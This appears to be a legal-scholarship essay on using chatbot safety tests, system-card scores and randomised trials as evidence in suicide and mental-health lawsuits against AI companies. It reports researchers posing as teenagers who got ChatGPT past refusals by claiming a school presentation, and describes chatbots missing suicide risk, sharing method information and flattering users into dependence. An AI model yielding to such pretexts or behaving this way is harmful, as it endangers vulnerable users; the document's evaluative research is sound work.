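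*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) compared an early version of VERA-MH with the judgement of clinicians. It used 90 conversations generated from ten user profiles, 30 each with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Three clinicians separately rated every conversation on whether the chatbot noticed signs of risk, asked about them, guided the user to human help, was supportive, and kept to the limits of an AI. On each point they could choose "best practice", "suboptimal", "high potential for harm" or "not relevant".

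"High potential for harm" made up 24% of the clinicians' ratings and 22% of the judge model's. In the judge model's ratings, the most common serious failure was not finding out whether the user was suicidal or unsafe, which happened in half of the conversations. In 23% the chatbot neither offered mental health resources nor encouraged the user to turn to someone they trusted. It shared information about possible methods in only two.

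These results support a claim that the chatbots, including GPT-4o, the model in *Raine*, had a defect. But they only partly match the lawsuits, because most plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT made things worse, and the test mainly showed it doing too little. OpenAI could again compare itself to the church counsellors in *Nally*.

### Researchers posing as teenagers

In 2025 researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, opened ChatGPT accounts as 13-year-olds and asked about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. When ChatGPT refused, they could often get an answer by saying they needed the information for a presentation. They also sent each of 60 prompts to the model 20 times through OpenAI's interface for software developers, and judged 53% of the 1,200 replies harmful.

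A state could use this test in a deception case. If a company says its chatbot never gives teenagers such advice, one transcript from a 13-year-old's account disproves the claim. The transcripts from the accounts are better evidence than the 53% figure. Because the researchers wrote the prompts to draw out harmful replies, the figure doesn't show how often real teenagers receive them. OpenAI can also object that the figure came from the developer interface, which has no teenager's account behind it and may lack safeguards that the app has.

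Testers who pose as children can also prove that an age check is weak, which is one of the few defects that Judge Gonzalez Rogers let plaintiffs pursue in the federal social media cases. The check is weak if an adult can open an account after entering a child's date of birth, or if a child can open one after entering an adult's. Anyone can repeat this test, and nobody has to judge whether a reply was harmful.

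### Scores in system cards

Developers publish their own results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. One of Anthropic's 2026 cards has separate sections on child safety, suicide and self-harm, and disordered eating. In October 2025, OpenAI added tests of mental health and emotional reliance (unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT) and used them to compare two versions of GPT-5. A language model grades each reply, and the score is the share of replies that don't break the company's policies. Subtracting the scores that OpenAI reported from 1 gives the share that did:

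| Test | Replies that broke the policies, August 2025 version | Replies that broke the policies, October 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 73% | 7% |
| Emotional reliance | 49% | 2% |
| Self-harm intent | 13% | 7% |

The drop on the mental health test looks like strong evidence of a safer alternative design. Courts often exclude evidence of later improvements, but California's Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the state's rule excluding such evidence doesn't apply to strict liability claims.

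The size of the improvement is less certain. OpenAI says in its card for GPT-5.2 that it built these tests around cases its existing models were not yet handling well. Suppose an old model and a new one each mishandle 10% of conversations, and their failures are unrelated. On a test built entirely from conversations the old model mishandled, the old model will fail every time and the new one only about 10% of the time, even though the two are equally safe. This effect may explain part of the drop from 73% to 7%. Some of the drop is probably real, since OpenAI also estimated a large fall in bad replies in actual use.

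The scores also don't show how often ordinary users get bad replies, because the test conversations aren't typical. In its card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI describes them as close to a "worst case" and typically very long, with bad replies from older models inserted in the earlier turns. The tests are still good evidence of foreseeability, because a company that tests for emotional reliance knows it can happen.

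Newer models aren't always safer. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than the company's recent models had. That month, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra applied age-appropriate limits for under-18s more consistently than GPT-5.6 Sol. To prove OpenAI's claim false, a state would have to test both models, because a bad reply from Astra alone wouldn't show how the two compare.

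OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also states that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings", which could help plaintiffs. The statement is about tests of whether the model's good behaviour carries over to new situations, not tests about suicide, but the same reasoning applies to any company that cites a near-perfect score as proof of safety.

### From a bad reply to an injury

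Suppose Tess's expert runs a test like VERA-MH on Pally 3, and in half of the conversations Pally never asks a suicidal user whether she is safe. A jury could infer that Pally probably failed Tess in the same way, but not that asking her would have kept her out of hospital. A rating of "high potential for harm" is a clinician's prediction about a reply, and the test doesn't measure any health outcomes that could confirm it.

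No published study appears to have checked whether people who use chatbots with low safety scores come to more harm than similar people who use high-scoring ones. Car safety engineers have made this kind of check by comparing the forces on crash-test dummies with injuries to real bodies, so they know roughly what a reading means for a driver. Until someone does the same for chatbots, an expert can't convert a test score into a relative risk. Tess would still need evidence from people, such as the trials with human users, to prove general causation.

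### Would a judge trust the scores?

A judge applying *Daubert* would ask about the error rate. Bentley and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.81 between the judge model, a version of GPT-4o, and the clinicians' majority view. A majority view reduces the effect of individual mistakes, so the higher figure doesn't show that the model is better than a clinician. When the researchers treated the model as one more rater, agreement was 0.76.

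Some of the disagreements behind these figures were serious. When two clinicians differed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". The clinicians also all worked for Spring Health and had trained on its scoring guide. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) describes an earlier attempt in which 15 clinicians agreed with one another on only 36% to 48% of conversations, depending on what they were rating. Revising a guide after a poor result is normal, but a defence lawyer would ask whether clinicians outside Spring Health would reach the same ratings.

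The judge model, GPT-4o, gave an acceptable rating where a clinician saw a high potential for harm in 61 of 1,350 comparisons, or 4.5%. But the clinicians saw a high potential for harm only about 323 times, so the model missed about 19% of the cases that matter most. Measured against the majority view, the four models that Bentley and colleagues tried as judges missed between 15% and 23%. GPT-4o also raised 53 false alarms, which nearly offset its 61 misses in the total number of failures. Its ratings are therefore better evidence of how often a chatbot fails than of whether it failed in any one conversation. An expert assessing Tess's own chats with Pally should have clinicians read them.

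The grading is repeatable. When the same model judged the same 90 conversations five times, its agreement with itself was between 0.92 and 0.98. But a new set of simulated conversations could still give a chatbot a different score. With only 30 conversations per chatbot, a failure rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way, and probably more, because the conversations share ten profiles.

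The simulated users are the weakest part of the test. Clinicians rated the realism of their communication 2.9 out of 5 on average, and some found them repetitive. The researchers instructed each simulated user to show one of three levels of openness about suicidal thoughts, but the clinicians' ratings matched the intended level only 36.5% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. The test may therefore include fewer users who hide their suicidal thoughts than its designers intended, and those users are the hardest for a chatbot to help.

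The conversations were also limited to 20 turns or 4,000 words, while Adam Raine and Tess talked to their chatbots for months. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions, so a good score over 20 turns is weak evidence that a chatbot is safe after thousands of turns. A bad score is more informative, because a chatbot that misses the danger in a short conversation is unlikely to be reliable in a long one.

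Other considerations favour admitting the study: it has passed peer review, anyone can inspect the test's code, and the researchers don't appear to have designed it for a lawsuit. But they write that no universal standards exist for deciding whether a chatbot is safe, which makes general acceptance hard to show. They also warn against treating the test as a comprehensive certification, so a good result would not entitle Pally's maker to advertise the app as "proven safe for teens".

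### Whether the testers used the plaintiff's chatbot

A chatbot's behaviour depends on both its model and what a company adds to it, which includes a system prompt (standing instructions that the user doesn't see) and may include memory, filters and age settings. Anthropic reported that some of Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5's responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm had become worse, and that it largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, its own chat site. Someone who tested the models without that prompt would have found a problem that most visitors to the site no longer faced. A companion app that another company built on the same models, without that prompt, could still have had the problem.

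Even a matching name and version number don't prove that a test covered the model a person used. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 system card compares the new model with the latest versions of older ones, which may differ from the versions people used at launch. GPT-4o changed several times under one name. An expert in *Raine* would need the version Adam used in the weeks before he died, with the same system prompt and whatever the app had stored about him. Only OpenAI is likely to have all of that, so his parents' lawyers may have to ask the court to order the company to preserve it and let their expert test it.

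### Proposed Rule 707

Many of these tests rely on grades assigned by an AI model, so lawyers have to consider how courts treat AI-generated evidence. Rule 702 already applies when an expert witness relies on such grades. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) explains a proposed Rule 707, which would cover AI output that a party offers without an expert. That output would have to meet Rule 702's reliability standards if it would count as expert testimony coming from a person.

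The proposal is not in force and may never be. After public comment, the committee, chaired by Judge Jesse Furman, revised the draft in May 2026 but decided not to publish it for further comment until technology experts had examined it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was then more than three years from taking effect. The committee scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule was necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider project on AI evidence.

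Even if the rule took effect, it would probably not cover a transcript in which Pally ignores a simulated user's distress, because the transcript records how the product behaved and a lawyer would not be offering Pally's words as an expert opinion. A grade of "high potential for harm" is much closer to an expert opinion. Under the revised draft, a party who wanted to show the jury that grade would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the AI reliably produced it. A judge could accept other proof only in exceptional circumstances, such as convincing validation studies with a low error rate. A grader that misses about a fifth of the most harmful replies would have difficulty meeting that condition.

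Even without the draft rule, judges could use Rule 702 to ask the questions in its explanatory note. Furman lists whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, whether others can reproduce its output, and whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it. VERA-MH does well on reproducing grades, but its developer's own staff did the main validation, and they tested general-purpose chatbots rather than companion apps. A company that defends itself with scores from a private grader would have more trouble unless it gives the other side access to the grader.

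A plaintiff can more easily introduce a company's own published scores as evidence against it, because courts usually admit a party's own statements when its opponent offers them. OpenAI would find it awkward to argue that the grader it chose was too unreliable to show that the August version of GPT-5 failed.

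## How to design an evaluation that yields causal evidence

A failed safety test is several causal steps away from an injury. For a design feature to injure someone, it has to change what the chatbot says or does, that change has to affect the user's state of mind, and the effect has to make the user ill. No published programme of research appears to have tested all of these steps for a single feature of any chatbot. Researchers could start most of the necessary studies now, and they should do the cheap ones first to find out which features are worth testing in an expensive trial.

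### From the feature to the injury

To test the effect of Pally's memory, testers could run Pally 3 twice against the same simulated users, once with stored memories and once without, over what the software treats as thirty successive evenings. They would count how often each version discourages the user from seeing friends or presses her to come back. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) describe a suitable method in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*. Their simulated users have specific psychiatric vulnerabilities, and the software scores every exchange on 13 kinds of risk, so a tester can see whether the risk builds up during a conversation. The researchers found the highest risk where supportive replies fed the user's problem, for example by repeatedly reassuring an anxious person. A difference between the two versions of Pally would be evidence of a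 defect and of a feasible safer design.

The next study needs human participants, with researchers randomly assigning adults to use the chatbot Pally with or without memory for a couple of months and measuring their dependence, sleep and time with friends. A state could use the result to defend a content-neutral law, and a plaintiff could use it to show a plausible mechanism. Proving general causation of an illness requires a longer trial in which clinicians diagnose the participants.

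The long trial should measure every step in the same people: what Pally said to them, how dependent they became, and who fell ill. Combining shorter studies instead can treat a correlation as a causal effect. Suppose memory raises dependence by 0.3 standard deviations, and people who are one standard deviation more dependent later score 0.2 standard deviations higher on depression. Multiplying the two gives an effect of 0.06 standard deviations, but the second figure is only a correlation. Lonely people may be both more dependent and more depressed, and an expert who multiplied the figures would be asking the judge to overlook this.

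### The central trial

The reference group would use Pally as its maker sells it, with memory, flattery, no time limit and a hotline number for users in crisis. Four other groups would each get a version that differs in one respect. One version forgets past conversations, another is friendly without flattering, a third ends sessions after an hour, and the last connects users in crisis directly to a counsellor instead of showing a number. If fewer people become depressed using the version without memory than using the original, the difference is the but-for effect of memory. Testing a claim that the company should have warned Tess's parents would also require a group with no chatbot.

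The topics and the information have to be the same for both groups. The companies' lawyer asked Kara Bagot about this at her deposition. To test flattery, one model could write a plain answer and another could rewrite it with or without praise, so that both groups receive the same facts. Memory is harder to isolate, because a chatbot that remembers a girl's quarrel with her mother will bring it up. Researchers can give both groups the same choice of topics and have raters check samples of the conversations, but they can't make the conversations identical. They don't have to if the claim is about the decision to build in memory, since anything Pally says as a result of remembering is part of that decision's effect.

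Researchers have to confirm that the chatbot versions they compare differed in use. *MEM-STRESS* (2026), a field study of a chatbot for stress, gave two groups of 30 people chatbots that held different things in memory. A language model sorted the messages from 773 sessions by which memories the chatbot had drawn on, and the researchers confirmed the labels. They also read one full session from each of 15 randomly chosen people per group. Without a check like this, a finding that memory does no harm could mean that the chatbot hardly used it. *GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression* (2025), a pilot trial with Afghan women, left memory out altogether because being remembered might have made participants uneasy. It suggests that later trials give memory to only some participants.

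The trial should last at least a year, because Tess became ill in her eighth month. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) explains that dose covers both the size and the duration of an exposure, and the existing trials had little of either. To reach a realistic dose, researchers should recruit people who already spend hours a day with a companion app. They should also recruit new users, because a trial of heavy users alone would show only what happens when someone cuts back or loses a feature, not what happens to people who never had the feature.

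Several precautions would make the results easier to defend under Rule 702:

- *Preregistration.* The plan names the main outcome and the vulnerable groups. Schachtman Law, a litigator's blog, quotes a court that found one statistician's reports "marred by a selective review of data", and a public plan makes that accusation much harder to sustain.
- *A frozen version.* The model, system prompt and filters stay the same throughout. If the maker has to fix something dangerous, every group gets the fix on the same day and the researchers record the date.
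- *Retained logs.* Experts on both sides can check the timestamped conversations later, with names removed.
- *Independent analysis.* A university team controls the random assignment and analyses the data. The company supplies the software but can't veto publication. Neither side's lawyers should pay for the work, or a judge could treat it as research done for the lawsuit.
- *Diagnosed outcomes.* Clinicians interview participants without knowing which version they used. A plaintiff with severe depression then has evidence about severe depression.
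- *Full follow-up.* The researchers count everyone in the group she was assigned to, even if she stops using the app. The four-week ChatGPT trial left most of its recruits out of its results, and a court would have reason to distrust a year-long trial that did the same.

Participants can't be entirely blind to which version they have, since they will notice if the chatbot doesn't remember their names. But researchers don't have to tell them which feature is being tested, so expectations should affect the results less than in studies where people knowingly give up Facebook.

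### How many people it needs

For an outcome that a person either has or doesn't have, the number needed in each group is

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates in the two groups. The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which means that the trial would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. For an average score, n = 2 × 7.84/d², where d is the difference in standard deviations.

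| Outcome | Difference to detect | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Depression score | d = 0.1 | about 1,570 |
| Diagnosed severe depression | 1% against 2% | about 2,300 |
| A rare harm | 10 against 20 per 100,000 | about 235,000 |
| Suicide, if a feature raises the rate by a tenth | 14 against 15.4 per 100,000 | about 11.8 million |

Five groups of 2,300 come to about 11,500 people, which is large but feasible. To end with that many after losing track of a fifth of participants, the researchers would need to enroll about 14,500. Making four comparisons also raises the chance of a false positive. A stricter significance level of 1.25% for each comparison would correct for this, but each group would then need about 3,300 people.

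These numbers are enough to show that a feature does harm, but not that it more than doubles the risk, which some courts want for specific causation. Suppose 46 of 2,300 people become severely depressed with memory and 23 of 2,300 without it. The relative risk is 2, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 to 3.3. Tess's expert could say with some confidence that memory causes severe depression, but the odds that it caused more than half of the cases among people who had it would be roughly even. Her lawyers would still need evidence about Tess herself.

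Recruiting vulnerable people would greatly reduce the number of participants needed. Suppose that a tenth of users have a history of depression and that memory raises their yearly risk of a severe episode from 5% to 10%, while everyone else's risk is 0.5% either way. In a trial of the general population, the average risk would rise from 0.95% to 1.45%, and the researchers would need about 7,400 people per group. They would need only about 430 per group if they recruited people with a history of depression. The second trial would also give a jury much more relevant evidence about a girl who had been treated for anxiety, provided that the researchers recruited enough anxious users and specified in advance that they would examine them as a group.

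### Harms too rare for a trial

No one will recruit 235,000 volunteers, let alone 24 million. Even trials aimed at suicide rarely produce evidence about deaths. *Effectiveness and gender-tailoring of suicide prevention interventions for men*, a systematic review, found only one study that reported deaths, and no one in either group died. Suicide attempts are more common. *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide* reports 130 attempts among 19,639 depressed patients in antidepressant trials, or about 0.7%. If depressed chatbot users attempted suicide at that rate, a trial would need about 3,500 people per group to detect a doubling of the rate.

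The only realistic experiment for studying deaths is one that a company runs on its own users. In a staged rollout, the company introduces a change to a randomly chosen half of accounts and to the other half later. Companies already run short tests of this kind, but a two-week gap can't reveal an illness that takes months to develop. They would need to leave a longer gap and find out what happened to users' health.

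Linked records can supply the second part. In Denmark, one identity number connects a person's hospital, prescription and death records. Americans have no such number for their medical care, but researchers can match names and dates of birth against the National Death Index, and insurers hold records of diagnoses. A separate body could do the matching and return only totals for each half of the rollout. Nobody would have to read any conversations, which makes this design less intrusive than the central trial. But the matching would miss many people who use chatbots under false names or no name at all, and those who conceal their use may be among the people at greatest risk.

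State laws will create a rougher experiment. New York's law on chatbots and minors, which LaCasse describes in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers 12 categories of unsafe features. Most of California's new duties begin six months later. If hospital admissions for depression fell among New York's teenagers in the first half of 2027 but not among California's, that would be some evidence that the law worked. It would not show which of the 12 categories mattered. If companies make the changes nationwide in January, there will be nothing to compare.

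### Surrogate outcomes

Researchers who can't count deaths may measure something more common instead, such as depression scores or the share of users who show signs of suicidal planning. Medical trials routinely use these surrogate outcomes, for example blood pressure in place of strokes. In *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024) cite estimates that between 20% and 78% of trials use a surrogate as their main outcome, depending on the field and the definition. They warn that these trials can miss harms because they tend to be small and short.

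A treatment can also improve a surrogate while worsening the outcome it stands in for. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. When researchers ran a trial that counted deaths, more patients died on two of the drugs than on a placebo. Similarly, a flattering companion chatbot might lower a lonely man's depression score by improving his mood every evening, but raise his risk of suicide by persuading him that he doesn't need a psychiatrist.

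*Reading, Conducting, and Developing Systematic Review and Individual Patient Data Meta-Analyses* distinguishes two kinds of evidence for a surrogate. Individual-level evidence shows that people with worse scores have worse outcomes. A single study can establish this, and many have done so for depression and suicide. Trial-level evidence shows that treatments that change the score more also change the final outcome more. The heart drugs failed this second test, which requires a collection of trials.

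Suppose researchers ran staged rollouts of ten different features and plotted each feature's effect on depression scores against its effect on hospital admissions. If the points lay close to a line, with a score shift of 0.05 accompanying 4% more admissions and a shift of 0.10 accompanying 8%, the researchers could use an eleventh feature's effect on scores to predict its effect on admissions. If the points were scattered, they could not make that prediction, even if the scores strongly predicted which individuals went to hospital.

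Someone has to run the large studies first. Manyara and colleagues recommend that trials with a surrogate also record the final outcome where they can, so that others can pool the results later. A chatbot trial could do this with little extra work by asking participants for permission to check their medical records in future years. Until someone has pooled the results, experts should treat a worse score as evidence of distress and not as a forecast of deaths. Judge Corley, who would not accept autistic traits as a substitute for diagnosed autism, would probably insist on this. A claim like Tess's can still proceed, because she is suing over depression, which clinicians can diagnose directly.

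### Research with teenagers

Defendants will always point out that trials on adults don't show how a chatbot affects minors, so the research eventually has to include minors. The federal rules on government-funded research, which many universities apply to all their studies, require a parent's permission and normally the child's own agreement. If the risk is more than minimal, an ethics board can generally approve the study only if it might benefit the children in it, or if the extra risk is minor and the study should yield vital knowledge about their condition. A study that gave depressed sixteen-year-olds a more manipulative chatbot to see what happens would meet neither condition.

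Testing a protective feature avoids most of these problems. Researchers recruit teenagers who already use Pally and randomly assign half of them to a version with a one-hour limit, so nobody gets a worse version than they had before. If severe depression is half as common with the limit, it is twice as common without it, and the trial has therefore measured how the lack of a limit affects Pally's teenage users.

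A California law, SB 1119, creates an unusual new opportunity to do this. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, and *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) describes the statute, which is named after Adam Raine. From 1 July 2027, a companion chatbot that allows users under 18 must by default turn off persistent memory and push notifications, end a session after an hour and stop after two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. The law's definition of a companion chatbot probably covers some general-purpose chatbots too. Lecher reported that OpenAI supported the law.

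Companies therefore have to build these protections anyway, and they have about seven months left to introduce them in random order. A company could give the one-hour limit to a randomly chosen half of its teenage users in January and the rest in June, and do the same for the memory and notification protections, with a separate random draw for each. Every teenager would have every protection before the law required it. If the company turns everything on for everyone on the same day, researchers will be able to study only the combined effect of the protections, and only by comparing one year with another.

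After July, researchers have fewer options for trials in California. Parents may still turn memory back on, so researchers could randomly choose which parents receive a detailed explanation of the setting and compare their children with those of the other parents. No trial there could lawfully keep a flattering version for comparison, because the law, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires reasonable measures against "excessive praise or flattery" for every child, even if their parents don't mind it. When a company finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide, the law lets it choose between notifying a linked parent and giving the child a direct connection to a crisis line. Nobody knows which works better, and researchers could randomise between the two where notifying the parent would not endanger the child.

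Researchers who run a trial with teenagers will find some who are suicidal. *Leveraging latent profile analysis to synthesize childhood and adolescent risk factors* reports that 46 of 1,142 participants said they had thought about suicide in the past year. Staff immediately transferred each of these calls to a clinically trained researcher and told parents, as the young people's assent form had said they would. None of the 46 needed emergency intervention. At the same rate, a trial of 4,600 teenagers would produce about 185 such calls, and the researchers would have to pay clinicians to take them.

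This protection will tend to make the trial understate the harm, because having a clinician phone every suicidal participant makes it safer than Pally in ordinary use. Excluding people at risk is no better. *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide* reports that trials of new therapies commonly exclude them, and that in a consensus statement, prominent psychiatric researchers found this practice hard to justify. They also opposed placebo groups for people at significant risk. For chatbots, this suggests that every participant should get a proper crisis response and the trial should vary something else.

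An independent committee should review the results as they come in and stop the trial if one version is clearly doing harm, under a rule the researchers set beforehand. Testing the results five times at the usual 5% significance level gives about a 14% chance of a false alarm, so each early look needs stronger evidence than the final one. The company's expert would also be right to tell the jury that a trial stopped early tends to exaggerate the effect, because the committee is most likely to stop it when chance has inflated the difference.

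Requiring parental consent also biases the sample, because it leaves out teenagers who hide their chatbot use from their parents. A rollout to all accounts would include them, but companies have run into trouble for experimenting on users without asking, as Facebook did in 2014 when it published a study that had altered the feeds of nearly 700,000 people to see whether their moods changed. An ethics board is more likely to waive individual consent if the study varies only how soon each teenager receives a protection.

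### Who holds the data

Only the companies can run a staged rollout, and they have a strong reason not to study its effects on health. A company that finds harm has created evidence that it knew, as Meta did with its study of people who stopped using Facebook. If it never looks, it can tell the jury that nobody has proved harm. Companies also have some reason to look, because the judge in the federal social media cases barred the defence's experts from testifying that the products were harmless, and a good experiment would have given them a basis for that testimony. Even so, most companies still have more to lose by looking than by not looking.

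Adam's Law only partly changes this. Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, a company must assess the risk of physical, financial and severe psychological harm to children. But it may rely entirely on public benchmarks if it explains why it did nothing more, so it can comply without studying any children. The June draft went further and required the assessment to consider "empirical data from actual use", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). The independent audits in the final law check whether a company has the required controls and procedures, so a chatbot that makes children ill could still pass an accurate audit.

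The June draft would also have let qualified researchers use anonymised, aggregated data from the audits. In CalChamber's *Coalition Letter on CA SB 1119* (2026), industry groups had objected to sharing audits with researchers, citing the need to protect sensitive business information. The official digest of the final law mentions no access for researchers, and the law makes any audit report that the attorney general obtains confidential. Protecting business secrets is a fair reason to withhold a system prompt or source code, but not the number of teenagers in each half of a rollout who later went to hospital.

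When a company knows that a child has died or seriously harmed herself because of her conversations with its chatbot, or has warned a parent of an imminent threat, the law requires it to keep for at least three years the conversations that indicate the danger. The law does not require it to keep the conversations of similar children who came to no harm. Without those, no one can tell whether the chatbot treated the injured child differently. It would help if companies also preserved a random sample of other accounts, under the same protection.

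European researchers may get better access to company data. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission placed ChatGPT under the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. From January 2027, approved researchers will be able to request OpenAI's internal data to study systemic risks, including risks to minors and to mental wellbeing (Vermeulen and Lemoine, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, 2026). Researchers have been able to make such requests to other large platforms since 29 October 2025 (European Commission, *New measures unlock access to data from largest online platforms*, 2025). A research team could ask for the results of experiments that OpenAI has already run, and an American expert could cite what the team published.

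OpenAI will have arguments against such a request. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, so OpenAI could argue that the designation doesn't cover a teenager talking about her loneliness, because she isn't searching for anything. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but they consider the question open. Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, says in *Vetted Researcher Data Access* that requests must also be limited, necessary and proportionate, which favours asking for totals rather than transcripts. And a right to see existing data doesn't let anyone make OpenAI run a new experiment.

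Two recent papers propose stronger duties. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) calls for publicly funded outside evaluations, access to interaction data for independent researchers, and formal documentation of every model change. Documenting changes would cost very little and would make each update usable as a natural experiment. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) suggests adapting Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which doctors and patients report suspected side effects of drugs. Such a scheme would help researchers notice unexpected harms, but because reporting is voluntary, it couldn't show how common they were.

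Privacy protections can limit the evidence available to plaintiffs as well as companies. A teenager who confides in Pally during a research trial may not want her words read out in someone else's lawsuit. American researchers can obtain a certificate of confidentiality, which generally bars them from disclosing identifiable records in court without the participant's consent. They should get one and tell participants plainly that both sides' experts may still examine the data after names are removed.

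### Which study answers which question

| Study | Legal question it helps to answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated-user test of two versions | Was there a defect, and was a safer design feasible? Was a safety claim false? | Whether anyone came to harm |
| Short randomised trial with symptom scores | Is there a mechanism? Is the harm behind a content-neutral law real? | Whether the feature causes illness |
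| Year-long randomised trial with diagnoses | General causation, and the but-for effect of one feature | What caused one person's illness |
| The same trial in a prespecified vulnerable group | How large is the risk for someone like the plaintiff? | Whether she would have fallen ill anyway |
| Staged rollout with linked records | General causation for attempts and deaths | The role of particular messages |
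| Comparison of states before and after a law | Does the remedy reduce the harm? | Which part of the law worked |
| Blind rating of transcripts from harmed and unharmed users | Did the chatbot treat the plaintiff unusually? Could the company have foreseen the harm? | How she would have fared without it |

Adam's Law makes the third row more valuable because it allows a child who suffers "actual harm as a result of a violation" to sue, or a parent to sue on her behalf. If Pally's maker illegally left memory on, Tess would have to prove that the memory harmed her, and the central trial makes the comparison she would need.

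### Objections

A two-group trial of 4,600 people would cost $4.6 million, assuming a plausible $1,000 per participant for payments, interviews and record checks. A large company would spend less on that study than on losing one case like K.G.M.'s, in which the Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million, and the results could inform dozens of other cases. Universities and start-ups would struggle to raise that much, which is an argument for a shared fund or for joint trials of features that many companies use. A staged rollout costs far less because the company is going to release the change anyway.

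Model turnover is a more serious problem. By the time a year-long trial of Pally 3 is published, most users will be on Pally 5. Running the simulated-user tests on each new version would help show whether the trial's result still applies. Courts can still use a late result to decide a lawsuit about Pally 3, but regulators need answers sooner. They could borrow from drug research, where some trials run continuously, adding new treatments and dropping others. A continuous trial of chatbots could add each major version on release and compare it with the previous one.

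The research might clear the companies, as some campaigners may fear. The trial by Kirk and colleagues found no difference in wellbeing between users of warm and cold chatbots, and a longer study could find the same. Suppose 23 of 2,300 people whose chatbot had memory became severely depressed, and so did 23 of 2,300 whose chatbot had none. The confidence interval for the relative risk would run from about 0.6 to 1.8. That would rule out a doubling of the average risk, and a plaintiff who relied on population data alone would probably lose. It would not rule out a 50% increase or a large effect in a small group.

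Researchers should commit in advance to publishing their results even if they find no effect. Families' lawyers should want this too, because an expert whose study could only have come out one way is easy to cross-examine. If memory had no effect on average, Tess's case would depend on whether girls with her history differ from the average. Her expert could answer that only if the researchers had decided before the study began to recruit enough such girls.
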